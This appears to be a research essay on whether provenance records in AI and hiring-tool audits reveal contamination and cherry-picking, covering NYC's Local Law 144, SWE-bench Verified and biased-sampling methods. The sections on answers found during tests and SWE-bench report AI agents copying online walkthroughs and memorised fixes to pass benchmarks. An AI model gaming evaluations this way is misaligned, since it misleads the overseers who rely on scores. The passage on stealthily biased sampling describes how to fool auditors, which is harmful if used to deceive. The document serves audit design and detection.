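A large pool can hide a low impact ratio at a small employer. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and one employer supplied 100 of each. The tool selects half of the men at every employer. It selects 48% of the women at the other employers but only 25 of the 100 at this one, so the impact ratio there is 0.5. The pooled ratio rounds to 0.96 with or without this employer's records. The employer could post the pooled ratio and describe the source as "historical data from several employers" without breaking any rule about data.

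Missing data was common too. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the best and worst cases. If *x* applicants are unknown, and a group has *n* known applicants of whom the tool selected *s*, then the group's true selection rate lies between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

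Dividing both limits by the highest selection rate of any group turns the reported ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants in the city's sample audit into a range from 0.51 to 1.27. Across the real audits that gave the necessary numbers, the lower limit was under 0.8 for 70% of the ratios.

That 70% is a worst case, not an estimate of how many ratios concealed a breach. The calculation assigns every unknown applicant to one group at a time, which Gerchick and colleagues consider unrealistic. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even 28% is too high for readers to accept a reported pass without question.

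### What auditors described in private

The posted summaries contain little information about how auditors obtained their data. Groves and colleagues learned more by interviewing 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The law places duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records. Several interviewees described long struggles to get them, and some blamed nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers.

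One auditor complained that the city's guidance hardly covered how to sample the data. An auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", the interviewee said, but insisted they would never do so. Auditors also reported that people in the field still inferred race and sex from names, despite the ban. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, because that is roughly the national figure.

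In all these cases, an employer could accurately describe the source as "historical data from our applicants" without saying what people had done to the records afterwards, which is the part of a provenance record that matters most here. The interviews cannot show how common these practices are, because Groves and colleagues invited 42 people and some auditors with published audits declined to take part.

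### Enforcement

An employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Using one unaudited tool for a year could therefore lead to fines of up to $546,500. But the department has rarely pursued anyone, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mostly on complaints, but these seldom reached it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC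 Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt do not give the number for each type, so it is unclear how many involved data. They also have an interest in the subject because they write for DCI, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

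The choice of companies is more worrying than the number. The department took the 32 from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits, so its check could not catch an employer that had published nothing. This gives employers with flawed audits a reason not to publish them, since publishing would expose them to scrutiny they could otherwise avoid.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included reviewing audits better and checking that employers renew them every year. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

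Audit renewals need checking. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them. Some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier audit. Others replaced the earlier report at the same web address, so later readers could not compare the two.

### Weak enforcement or a weak duty

One explanation for this record is that the duty was never properly tested, because the definition let many employers exempt themselves and those that ignored the law ran little risk. This explains well why so few audits exist, and it explains some of the gaps in the published ones, such as the four reports with no identifiable type of data. Gerchick and colleagues also could not find the date the employer first used the tool, another required item, in 86% of the audits.

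The other explanation is that the required statement contains too little information to help, even when employers provide it. The published audits support this more strongly. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems they found to breaches of the rules. Even with perfect enforcement, the law would have allowed a pooled audit that omitted each employer's share of the data. It would also have allowed random scores, provided that the employer had too little historical data and described how the scores were generated. Some of this is the paper compliance that sceptics of disclosure expect, but much of it involved no evasion, because the city required so little.

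The disclosure requirement seems to have worked best where it was most specific. An employer that uses test data has to explain how the data was generated. Gerchick and colleagues worked from public documents, so they presumably learned about the random scores from such an explanation. For historical data, the general phrase "source and explanation" let employers omit the make-up of the pool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data was the employer's own. This comparison rests on a few audits, but it suggests that a regulator should ask for particular facts and numbers.

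The answers can be short. An employer could state that 200 of the 20,000 people in the pool had applied to it, all for sales jobs in 2025, and that the vendor had removed 1,100 incomplete applications. It would also help to state how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors explain in detail how they collected, combined and filtered the data, and suggest datasheets as one way to do it.

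Disclosing more about where the data came from would not fix the flaw in the impact ratio. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33. To see this disparity, a reader would need to know the employer's cut-off and the results at that point, but the law doesn't require disclosure of either.

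The disclosures were flawed, but they let outsiders find problems that a certificate of audit would not have revealed. Researchers discovered the random scores, the identical results, and tables in which the selection rate did not match the counts beside it. They also found that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together. In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, 96% of ratios were above 0.8, but with about 30 ratios per report, the other 4% would still average roughly one per report.

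The readers who benefited were researchers with months to spend, and there is little sign that job applicants did. The published counts made most of these discoveries possible. The explanations of the data helped in fewer cases, though they did help expose the random scores, which was an important discovery.

The city may soon provide a better test of the enforcement explanation. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If many more employers publish audits and readers still cannot tell whose applicants are in them, the wording of the requirement will be the more likely cause.

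## Does a provenance record reveal contamination?

A regulator could demand far more than New York's "source and explanation of the data", including when each test item was written and who has had access to it since. A reader would then know which items might have reached a system before the test. Showing that an item or its answer did reach the system usually takes other evidence, and what kind depends on how it got there.

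### Four routes

- Exact copies of test items end up in the training data, usually because somebody posted them online and the developer collected the page.
- Near-duplicates end up there instead, such as paraphrases, translations or the same problem in a different setting.
- The developer trains the system on similar tasks. No item leaks, but the system learns the pattern that the items follow.
- The system finds the answers during the test, on the web or in files that the tester left within reach.

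In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination routes by the safeguard each one defeats. Keeping a test set private stops leaks of the items themselves, whether word for word or paraphrased, but it does not stop a system from learning the documents the test writers drew on. The paper's example is a private genetics test built from published case reports. The reports are on the web, so the system can recall which gene goes with which disease instead of working it out, even though nobody leaked a question.

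### What exposure does to a score

Suppose a system has seen a share *c* of the test items. It answers a share *m* of those correctly, and a share *p* of the items it has not seen. Its observed score is

*S* = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cm*.

Suppose a system gets 60% of new items right (*p* = 0.60) and 95% of contaminated items right (*m* = 0.95), and 30% of the test items are contaminated (*c* = 0.30). Its score is 0.42 + 0.285 = 0.705. If the pass mark is 70%, the system passes, even though it gets only 60% of new items right.

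An auditor knows the observed score *S* and wants the true accuracy *p*, which is (*S* − *cm*)/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of test items the system had already seen and *m* is its accuracy on those items. But auditors rarely know *c* or *m*. If *m* is 0.95, a score of 0.705 could come from a system with a true accuracy of 0.68 that had seen 10% of the items, or from one with a true accuracy of 0.46 that had seen half of them.

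A provenance record can narrow that range. Suppose it shows that 30% of the items were public before the developer collected its training data, and that people wrote the rest afterwards. If exact copies are the only concern, *c* is at most 0.30. Since *m* cannot exceed 1, the true accuracy is at least (0.705 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 0.58. An auditor with item-level results can do better by scoring the newer 70% separately, which in this example would give the correct figure of 60%.

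In the invented audit, 140 of the 500 requests came from an old public benchmark. Without them, the assistant answered 346 of 360 safely, or 96.1%, compared with 96.0% overall. Memorised benchmark items therefore cannot explain the high score, and a reader can work that out without seeing any training data.

The formula assumes that seen and unseen items are equally hard, and that seeing one item does not help with another. The second assumption is wrong for some near-duplicates.

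### What each field contributes

| Field in the record | What a reader can infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Creation date, compared with the training cutoff | Exact copies of items written after the cutoff were not in the training data | Whether older sources or similar items were, and whether the stated cutoff is right |
| Public or private status | A developer is unlikely to have collected private items from the web by accident | Whether somebody passed them on |
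| Reuse of older benchmarks | How old the items really are | Whether the developer filtered them out of its training data |
| Model that generated the items | Which systems may have learned from similar output | Whether they did |
| Access history | Who had the opportunity to train on the items | Whether anyone took it |

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case that shows the value of dates. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and said there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. The comparison was small, and newer problems may be harder, but difficulty alone would rarely produce so complete a drop. Making the comparison required knowing when each problem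 appeared.

The relevant date is that of the underlying material. A benchmark released this year may contain questions from 2021, because many benchmarks reuse older questions. The training cutoff is also less straightforward than it sounds, because developers report it themselves and train a model in several stages, which may use data of different ages.

Access history matters because testing a model can reveal the test questions to its developer. When an evaluator sends questions to a model over the internet, the developer may store them and train a later model on them, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If an auditor has run a "private" set on five companies' models, each company may have a copy.

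The generating model is the easiest field to overlook. In the invented audit, one model wrote 350 of the 500 requests from a single template. If the developer used the same model to write safety training data, the assistant may have trained on very similar requests. Contamination could then affect 70% of the test, compared with the 28% that came from the public benchmark, and the check that cleared the benchmark items would not help detect it.

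### What only the developer can check

These fields all identify items at risk of contamination. To find out whether a system trained on those items, someone must search its training data, and for most leading models only the developer can do that.

Few developers used to report how much their training data overlapped with test data. Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers in 2024 and found adequate information on this overlap for nine. Four of the nine had open training data that anyone could search, and the developers of the other five had published their methods and results.

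Later studies also found little disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed this overlap. The earlier study used different criteria and covered different companies, so the two results do not establish a decline. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 38 documents, including developers' system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Only 21% of the documents mentioned direct leaks of the test items at all, and 5% addressed them fully. These percentages are approximate because the coders often disagreed about individual documents.

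Angulo and colleagues propose a short form that accepts "unknown" as an answer for each route if it comes with a reason: nobody outside could verify it, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. This would improve on the invented audit's sample record, where the developer "has not stated" whether it trained on the benchmark. A developer that had to choose between "we did not check" and "we will not tell you" would give readers some information either way.

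### Near-duplicates

Developers who do search their training data often look for matching strings of text, a method that easily misses paraphrases. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matches of 50 characters.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these filters miss. They used Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, and looked for "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model what it needs to solve that item. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the much larger initial data, then had a language model judge the closest matches. Every item in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the items in a Codeforces test set. No single standard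 filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a paper on a search tool for very large text collections, lists 36 more cases found only by searching for similar wording.

Exact copies can also go unnoticed. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's training data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because the team had published its training data, so the finding does not show that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose training data is not public.

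Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, to see how near-duplicates affect scores. Accuracy rose from about 66% to 86% on that half, and by the same amount on the other half, which had no reworked versions in the training data. An auditor who compared the two halves would have found no gap and might have concluded that the score was uncontaminated.

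In a second experiment, they mixed near-duplicates into ordinary training data at what they considered a realistic rate. Three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unpractised MuSR items than after clean training. They had estimated the rate from how often duplicates of one MBPP item occur, but applied it to 125 MuSR items at once, so 5% of the training examples imitated a single benchmark. That share seems high for a developer who is not aiming at the test. The effect also varies, and the reworked puzzles barely helped on ZebraLogic.

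Such a gain is misleading if it doesn't carry over to other tasks. After the MuSR training, the model's scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but they were close to chance anyway. After training on near-duplicates of MBPP, the model also improved on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like useful practice than a leak. Zhang and colleagues prefer "overlap" to "contamination" partly because overlap is not always bad.

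A provenance record cannot settle whether test items contaminated a system's training, but an auditor can test for it. Angulo and colleagues suggest choosing in advance changes that should not affect the items' difficulty, such as new names and numbers, then scoring the system on the original and altered items. A clearly lower score on the altered items is evidence that the system had learned the pattern of the originals.

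### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that became a standard measure of coding ability. Each task is based on a real problem that had already been fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Because the projects, problems and fixes were all public, anyone could trace the tasks' origins and see from the start that the answers were online. Developers continued to report scores for another 18 months.

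OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. One early sign of contamination was that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that its researchers had considered almost impossible. Passing one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

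OpenAI then had another model try to extract memorised details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text, which is strong evidence of exposure. But OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks were affected, so *c* is still unknown and nobody can correct the old scores.

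The company also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious flaws. Most often, the tests required a detail missing from the description, such as a function's name. These flaws make contamination matter more, because a system that has memorized the original fix passes while one that solves the problem in its own way fails.

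The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the full set. A system that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published its analysis was 80.9%. A capable system might guess some of the missing details, so 83.6% is not a strict ceiling, but a score well above it would need explaining. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* is now labeled "Flawed".

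Newer models still recall published fixes. Endor Labs, a security company with its own coding leaderboard, confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 tasks, almost always by using memorised fixes. Some developers act on concerns about contamination. Anthropic left out one benchmark because it could not resolve such concerns, according to *Section 6*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

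SWE-bench Verified therefore counts against the view that disclosure is enough. Its public history correctly showed the risk of contamination, but people kept relying on the scores until somebody demonstrated exposure.

### Answers found during the test

An AI agent with web access can look up an answer that was never in its training data. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, used a language model to search the logs of its earlier agent tests for this behaviour, and people confirmed the successful cases. The examples it published in late 2025 include the following:

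- On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, agents found walkthroughs online and copied the secret string that counts as the answer.
- On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 looked up a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and read the fix.
- Agents found a Cybench answer that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

These cases were rare. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found successful solutions of this kind in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs. Rates that low would hardly change a score, but they are minimums and come from models that are now well over a year old. On Cybench, CAISI found successful lookups only by o3 and GPT-5, among the most capable models it examined. Today's agents are better at searching, so the old rates are a poor guide to current tests.

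A creation date does not help here, because an agent can find the answer to an item that is newer than the model. Other fields still help. If a record showed that the items came from past hacking competitions, an auditor would know that walkthroughs probably exist and that the agent should not be able to reach them. Blocking the web entirely can be impractical, though. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed.

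Someone has to read the log of a run to find out whether the agent looked up an answer, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to do so. Angulo and colleagues point out that this kind of contamination is specific to one run of one system, so the makers of a benchmark cannot rule it out for everyone who uses it. The audit report therefore has to state whether the agent had web access, whether the tester cleared out leftover files, and whether anyone reviewed the logs.

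It should also state what the evaluator meant to allow. NIST treats a solution that violates the evaluator's intent as a measurement problem, regardless of what the model understood. Without a statement of that intent, a reader cannot tell whether looking something up was cheating or allowed.

### Records and statistical detectors

Outsiders who cannot search the training data can still look for traces of it in the model. Many detectors measure the probability the model assigns to a text, because ordinary training makes that probability high for text in the training data. Others test whether the model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in other orders.

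These methods work less well on models trained with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, often late in training. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately exposed models to test items during reinforcement learning. Existing detectors identified those items little better than chance, probably because this training rewards correct answers rather than particular text, and so leaves less of the trace that detectors look for.

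Their own detector has the model solve a problem twice, the second time in a different way. It compares how the model's uncertainty rises and falls over the two answers, because a model that was trained on the problem tends to follow the same solution path both times. The detector improved on earlier methods by up to 30% on a standard measure of detection accuracy. However, they tested it only on models with at most seven billion parameters, small by current standards, and the detector needs word-by-word probabilities that an outside auditor may not be able to get.

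*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that detection methods weaken after reinforcement learning, while the inflated scores remain. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a score is uncontaminated.

A provenance record can rule out some contamination, which no current detector can do, because its dates hold however the developer trained the model. If somebody wrote an item in November, training data that the developer finished collecting in June did not contain an exact copy. The record can also show how a leak could have happened, so the auditor knows whom to ask. This all depends on the dates being true, and publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the items when they were written would help to prove them.

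Contamination detectors work better than provenance records when the record is incomplete. If a contractor posted a private test set on a forum, an honest record would omit the leak unless somebody had noticed it, but a detector could still reveal it if the model recites the items word for word. Recitation also shows that the model was exposed to the items, which a record can never show.

The two are worth more together. Suppose a detector flags 80% of exposed items and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. Among items from an old public benchmark, where perhaps half are in the training data, a flagged item has an 80% chance of being exposed. Among private items written after the cutoff, where perhaps 2% have leaked, the chance is

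(0.02 × 0.8)/(0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 7.5%.

The same flag is good evidence in one group and nearly worthless in the other, so an auditor who doesn't know where the items came from can't tell whether to rely on it.

### Whether publishing the record causes contamination

Publishing the history of test items is much safer than publishing the items, as long as the auditor describes any generation prompt only in general terms. Auditors also need to be careful with details that identify a particular item. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only a task's identifier, the model returned details of the task description and the fix word for word. This worked because the model had already learned the task. An identifier can therefore prompt a model to reproduce an item that has become public, although it would reveal nothing about one that had stayed private.

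Agents that search the web raise a similar problem. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak: search results that expose a benchmark's name or question identifiers, pages that reveal the context of a question, and pages with both the question and its answer. The first kind contains no answers, but it can lead an agent to pages that have them. An audit report that listed identifiers or file locations could have the same effect.

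An auditor can avoid most of this by publishing the counts, dates, source types and filtering steps, and keeping identifiers, links and exact generation prompts with the items. Naming an old public benchmark adds little risk that models will be trained on it, because its questions are already online. If the test allows web searches, the tester can block the pages that host the benchmark.

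## Does a provenance record reveal cherry-picking?

An auditor can publish accurate counts, dates and filtering steps without showing whether someone chose the items because of the results they gave. Cherry-picking depends on what the person choosing already knew. An auditee that drops 1,500 of 2,000 requests after running a system on them can get almost any score it wants, but if it drops them before running any system, it can't easily tailor the filter to the score, though the filter may still be a poor one.

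The same is true of choices that don't involve items. A provenance record describes the evaluation inputs, so it covers the first row of the table below and perhaps part of the second. The other choices don't show up in the data, so readers need further disclosures to see them.

| What the auditee chooses | What the final dataset conceals | What would expose the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Items within a test | The rejected items, and how the system did on them | The number of candidates, the filter rules, and whether the rules came before the first run |
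| Tests within a suite | The tests with worse results | A list of every test run, with scores |
| Runs or settings | Earlier runs, and other prompts and settings | A log of all runs, including discarded ones |
| Model versions | The versions that scored lower | The number of versions tested, and their scores |

### Items within a test

Suppose the assistant in the invented audit would answer 1,600 (80%) of the 2,000 candidate requests safely. An auditee that knew the results could keep 480 requests with safe answers and 20 with unsafe ones, and report that 96% of the answers were safe. The 95% interval would still run from 94% to 97%, because the auditor calculates it from the 500 requests alone.

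A reader who knows the number of candidates can at least work out how much the rejected ones could change the result. Across all 2,000 requests, the share of safe answers could be as low as 24% (480/2,000) if every rejected request led to an unsafe answer, or as high as 99% (1,980/2,000) if every one led to a safe answer. If the auditee had started with 525 requests and dropped 25, the range would be only 91% to 96%. An auditor can narrow the range by testing a sample of the rejected requests.

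What a filter rule says matters as much as when it was written. "Remove exact duplicates" leaves little room for choice, no matter when staff apply it. But with "remove unclear requests", staff can decide which requests are unclear after seeing the answers, even if the auditee wrote the rule down before the first run.

Documentation of filters is often incomplete, even where nobody has an obvious motive to hide them. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for recommendation, search and similar tasks. Seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated, though the units differ between benchmarks, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. Most of the rules were fixed, such as a minimum number of ratings per user, so the audit is evidence of incomplete documentation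 rather than cherry-picking.

Li also gives a formula for how much the excluded items can matter when a test compares two systems. If a share *W* of the items is missing, the difference between the systems on all items is

*D*(all) = (1 − *W*) × *D*(kept) + *W* × *D*(excluded).

If 500 of 2,000 items are kept, *W* is 0.75. A system that leads by 4 points on the kept items would lose its overall lead if it trailed by more than 1.3 points on the excluded ones.

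### Filtering by a model's failures

To keep a test hard, some benchmark makers run one or more models on the candidate questions and drop those that too many models answer correctly. The Taiwan suite was filtered this way, and the score of a model not used in the filtering fell by 13 points. An auditee can do the reverse by removing the items its own system failed and calling them faulty. A provenance record could accurately describe both procedures as "filtered using model outputs".

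Readers also need to know which models did the filtering. Li gives a made-up example with a panel of four models, in which a question stays if fewer than half of them answer it correctly. Suppose exactly one model on the panel other than model A gets a question right. The question then stays if A fails it and is removed if A also gets it right. Whenever A's answer decides whether a question stays, the test keeps A's failures and drops its successes, so A can score no higher than it would have if an outside model had taken its place on the panel. This holds exactly only when the answers used for filtering are also the ones scored, but on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li found that the penalty carried over to another prompt format. When half the panel came from one line of models, other models from that line were at a small disadvantage too.

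*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a similar effect from filtering with a single model. Scores fell for every model, and stronger filtering models lowered them further. With the hardest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on two sets of language-inference questions, so a few answers could change a model's rank. The test could also be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. An auditee that wanted to beat a rival could therefore filter the questions with the rival's model, and the finished test would simply look difficult.

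Another objection, raised in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), is that this kind of filtering can stop a test from covering skills that the task requires but the filtering model has already mastered. If an auditee dropped from a safety test every request that the previous version of its model had refused, the test would provide no evidence about whether the new version still refuses them.

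### A biased sample that looks random

An auditee can also hide the signs of selection. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) describes how to do this in a fairness audit. A decision-maker, such as a lender, publishes a sample of its past decisions so that outsiders can check whether it approves two groups at similar rates. Every record is genuine, but the lender chooses which ones to publish.

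1. The lender sorts its records into four bins: approved and refused applicants from each group.
2. It picks one approval rate for both groups, which determines how many records to take from each bin. For 200 records and a rate of 60%, it takes 60 approved and 40 refused applicants from each group.
3. It gives every record a probability of selection that produces those numbers on average, while keeping the overall distribution as close as possible to that of an honest random sample.
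4. It draws the records and publishes them with the decisions.

A lender could skip the third step and draw at random within each bin. But the published applicants might then have noticeably odd incomes or ages for their group, which would reveal the selection.

Fukuchi and colleagues measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If μ holds the selection weights for the biased sample and ν the equal weights for an honest one, the distance is

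*W*(μ, ν) = min Σ *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) π*ᵢⱼ*.

Here *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) measures how different records *i* and *j* are, and π*ᵢⱼ* is the weight moved from *i* to *j*. The minimum is over all plans in which the weight moved out of each record adds up to its weight in μ, and the weight moved into it adds up to its weight in ν. Moving weight to a very similar applicant adds little to the total, so the lender in effect replaces inconvenient records with very similar ones that received the other decision. A computer can find the best plan for a few thousand records in seconds.

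The detector, the paper's term for the outsider trying to catch the lender, sees the published sample and an independent sample of applicants from the same population. The independent sample includes the applicants' features and group but not the lender's decisions, so the detector can't use it to recalculate the approval rates. The detector can only check whether the published applicants look like the independent ones.

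In a simulated example, incomes were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender approved one group above 0.3 and the other above 0.5, so the true approval rates were 70% and 50%. It published 200 of its 1,000 records. The detector used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two samples in the share of people below any given income. Over 100 repetitions, the lender cut the difference in approval rates in the published records from 20 points to under 10. When it aimed for 60% approval in both groups, the test flagged the sample about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honestly drawn sample.

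The test fails because the samples are too small. To bring the favoured group down from 70% to 60%, the lender has to raise the share of its published incomes below 0.3 from 30% to 40%, a gap of 0.1. With about 100 people from that group in each sample, the test detects only gaps larger than about 1.36 × √(2/100), or 0.19. With 1,000 people in each, the threshold would be 0.06, and the test would usually detect a gap of 0.1.

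Larger samples do not always help much. Fukuchi and colleagues also used real records from COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and published 2,000 of 4,000 records. The difference between Black and white defendants shrank sharply, yet the published records were as close to an independent sample as honest random draws were. They got similar results with a classifier trained on income data. Their theoretical result is consistent with this. It limits how much better than guessing a detector can do with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, even if the detector knows the true distribution, and the main term of that limit shrinks with the Wasserstein distance.

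A record of the published sample alone wouldn't reveal cherry-picking, since every row is real. A full provenance record would also include how the lender chose the sample. Disclosing that it chose 200 of 1,000 records to give both groups a 60% approval rate would end the deception. The lender could still commit the fraud, but it would have to make a false statement, such as claiming it chose the records at random, instead of merely publishing a misleading sample. Employers in New York can get a milder version of the effect by pooling their records with other companies', without any algorithm or false statement.

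A regulator with the full dataset is in a much stronger position because it can calculate the approval rates for everyone in it. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, where the supervisor can also check whether the auditee's sample is representative. They treated a sample as manipulated if it failed any of several statistical tests, and still found conditions in which an auditee could improve its impact ratio undetected. A sample that passes such tests is therefore weaker evidence than the full data.

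### Tests within a suite

An auditee can also run many tests honestly and report only some of them. There are 12!/(4! × 8!) = 495 ways to choose 4 benchmarks out of 12. Suppose two systems are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning any benchmark. The chance that the first wins four benchmarks chosen in advance is 1 in 16, or about 6%. The chance that it wins at least four of the twelve is

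1 − (1 + 12 + 66 + 220)/4,096 ≈ 93%.

Its maker could therefore almost always report four wins out of four. Even a perfect provenance record for each of the four benchmarks would contain nothing about the other eight.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of time-series datasets, shows how cherry-picking can make a method known to be useless look good. The method deletes the first quarter of every series before comparing them. It clearly beat the standard method on twenty datasets picked for the purpose, but across the whole archive it was no improvement. The paper adds that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing results.

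In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues ranked 13 serious forecasting methods by percentage error on different combinations of standard datasets, and counted how many could come first on at least one combination.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
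| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | Not stated | 77% (10 of 13) |

With four datasets, about as many as most forecasting papers report, researchers could truthfully rank any of six methods first by choosing different datasets. Going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but most methods could still reach the top three. These figures describe what someone could do by searching every combination of datasets, not how often researchers do it. Roque and colleagues also count accidentally selecting an unrepresentative set as cherry-picking.

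A missing test can also have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, so it no longer separates them well. But a developer might instead leave out a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. An audit report would distinguish these cases if it listed every test the auditee had run, with its score, and gave a reason for leaving any out of the main results.

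### Runs and settings

Evaluators can try several prompts, scoring programs or numbers of attempts on the same questions. Suppose a system isn't good enough to pass, but each setting gives it a 5% chance of passing by luck. With 11 independent settings, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The real chance would usually be lower, because settings tried on the same questions are rarely independent. But some settings change a score substantially, as the reworded prompt in the Taiwan suite did, so the auditee could also get a higher score by choosing a favorable setting.

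One dispute of this kind involved SWE-bench Verified. Reiter (2025), a researcher who writes about evaluation, describes how Alejandro Cuadron reran the benchmark on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than the company had reported. Reiter says OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but made comparison with other systems meaningless. This is a second-hand account of a social media thread, and it doesn't establish that OpenAI tried several setups and picked the best. A history of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be no use here, because both sides were using the same benchmark.

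The full log of runs that the international measurement network recommends is the disclosure that would help.

### Model versions

An auditee can also test many versions of a system and submit the one that scores highest. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their shared mean. If each version answers 95% of requests safely, the standard deviation on a 500-item test is √(0.95 × 0.05/500), or just under one percentage point, so the highest of the 27 scores would be about 97%.

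Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the expected gain from picking the best score. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, that gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the best version would still score about 96.4%, enough to pass a 96% threshold even though every version's true score is below it.

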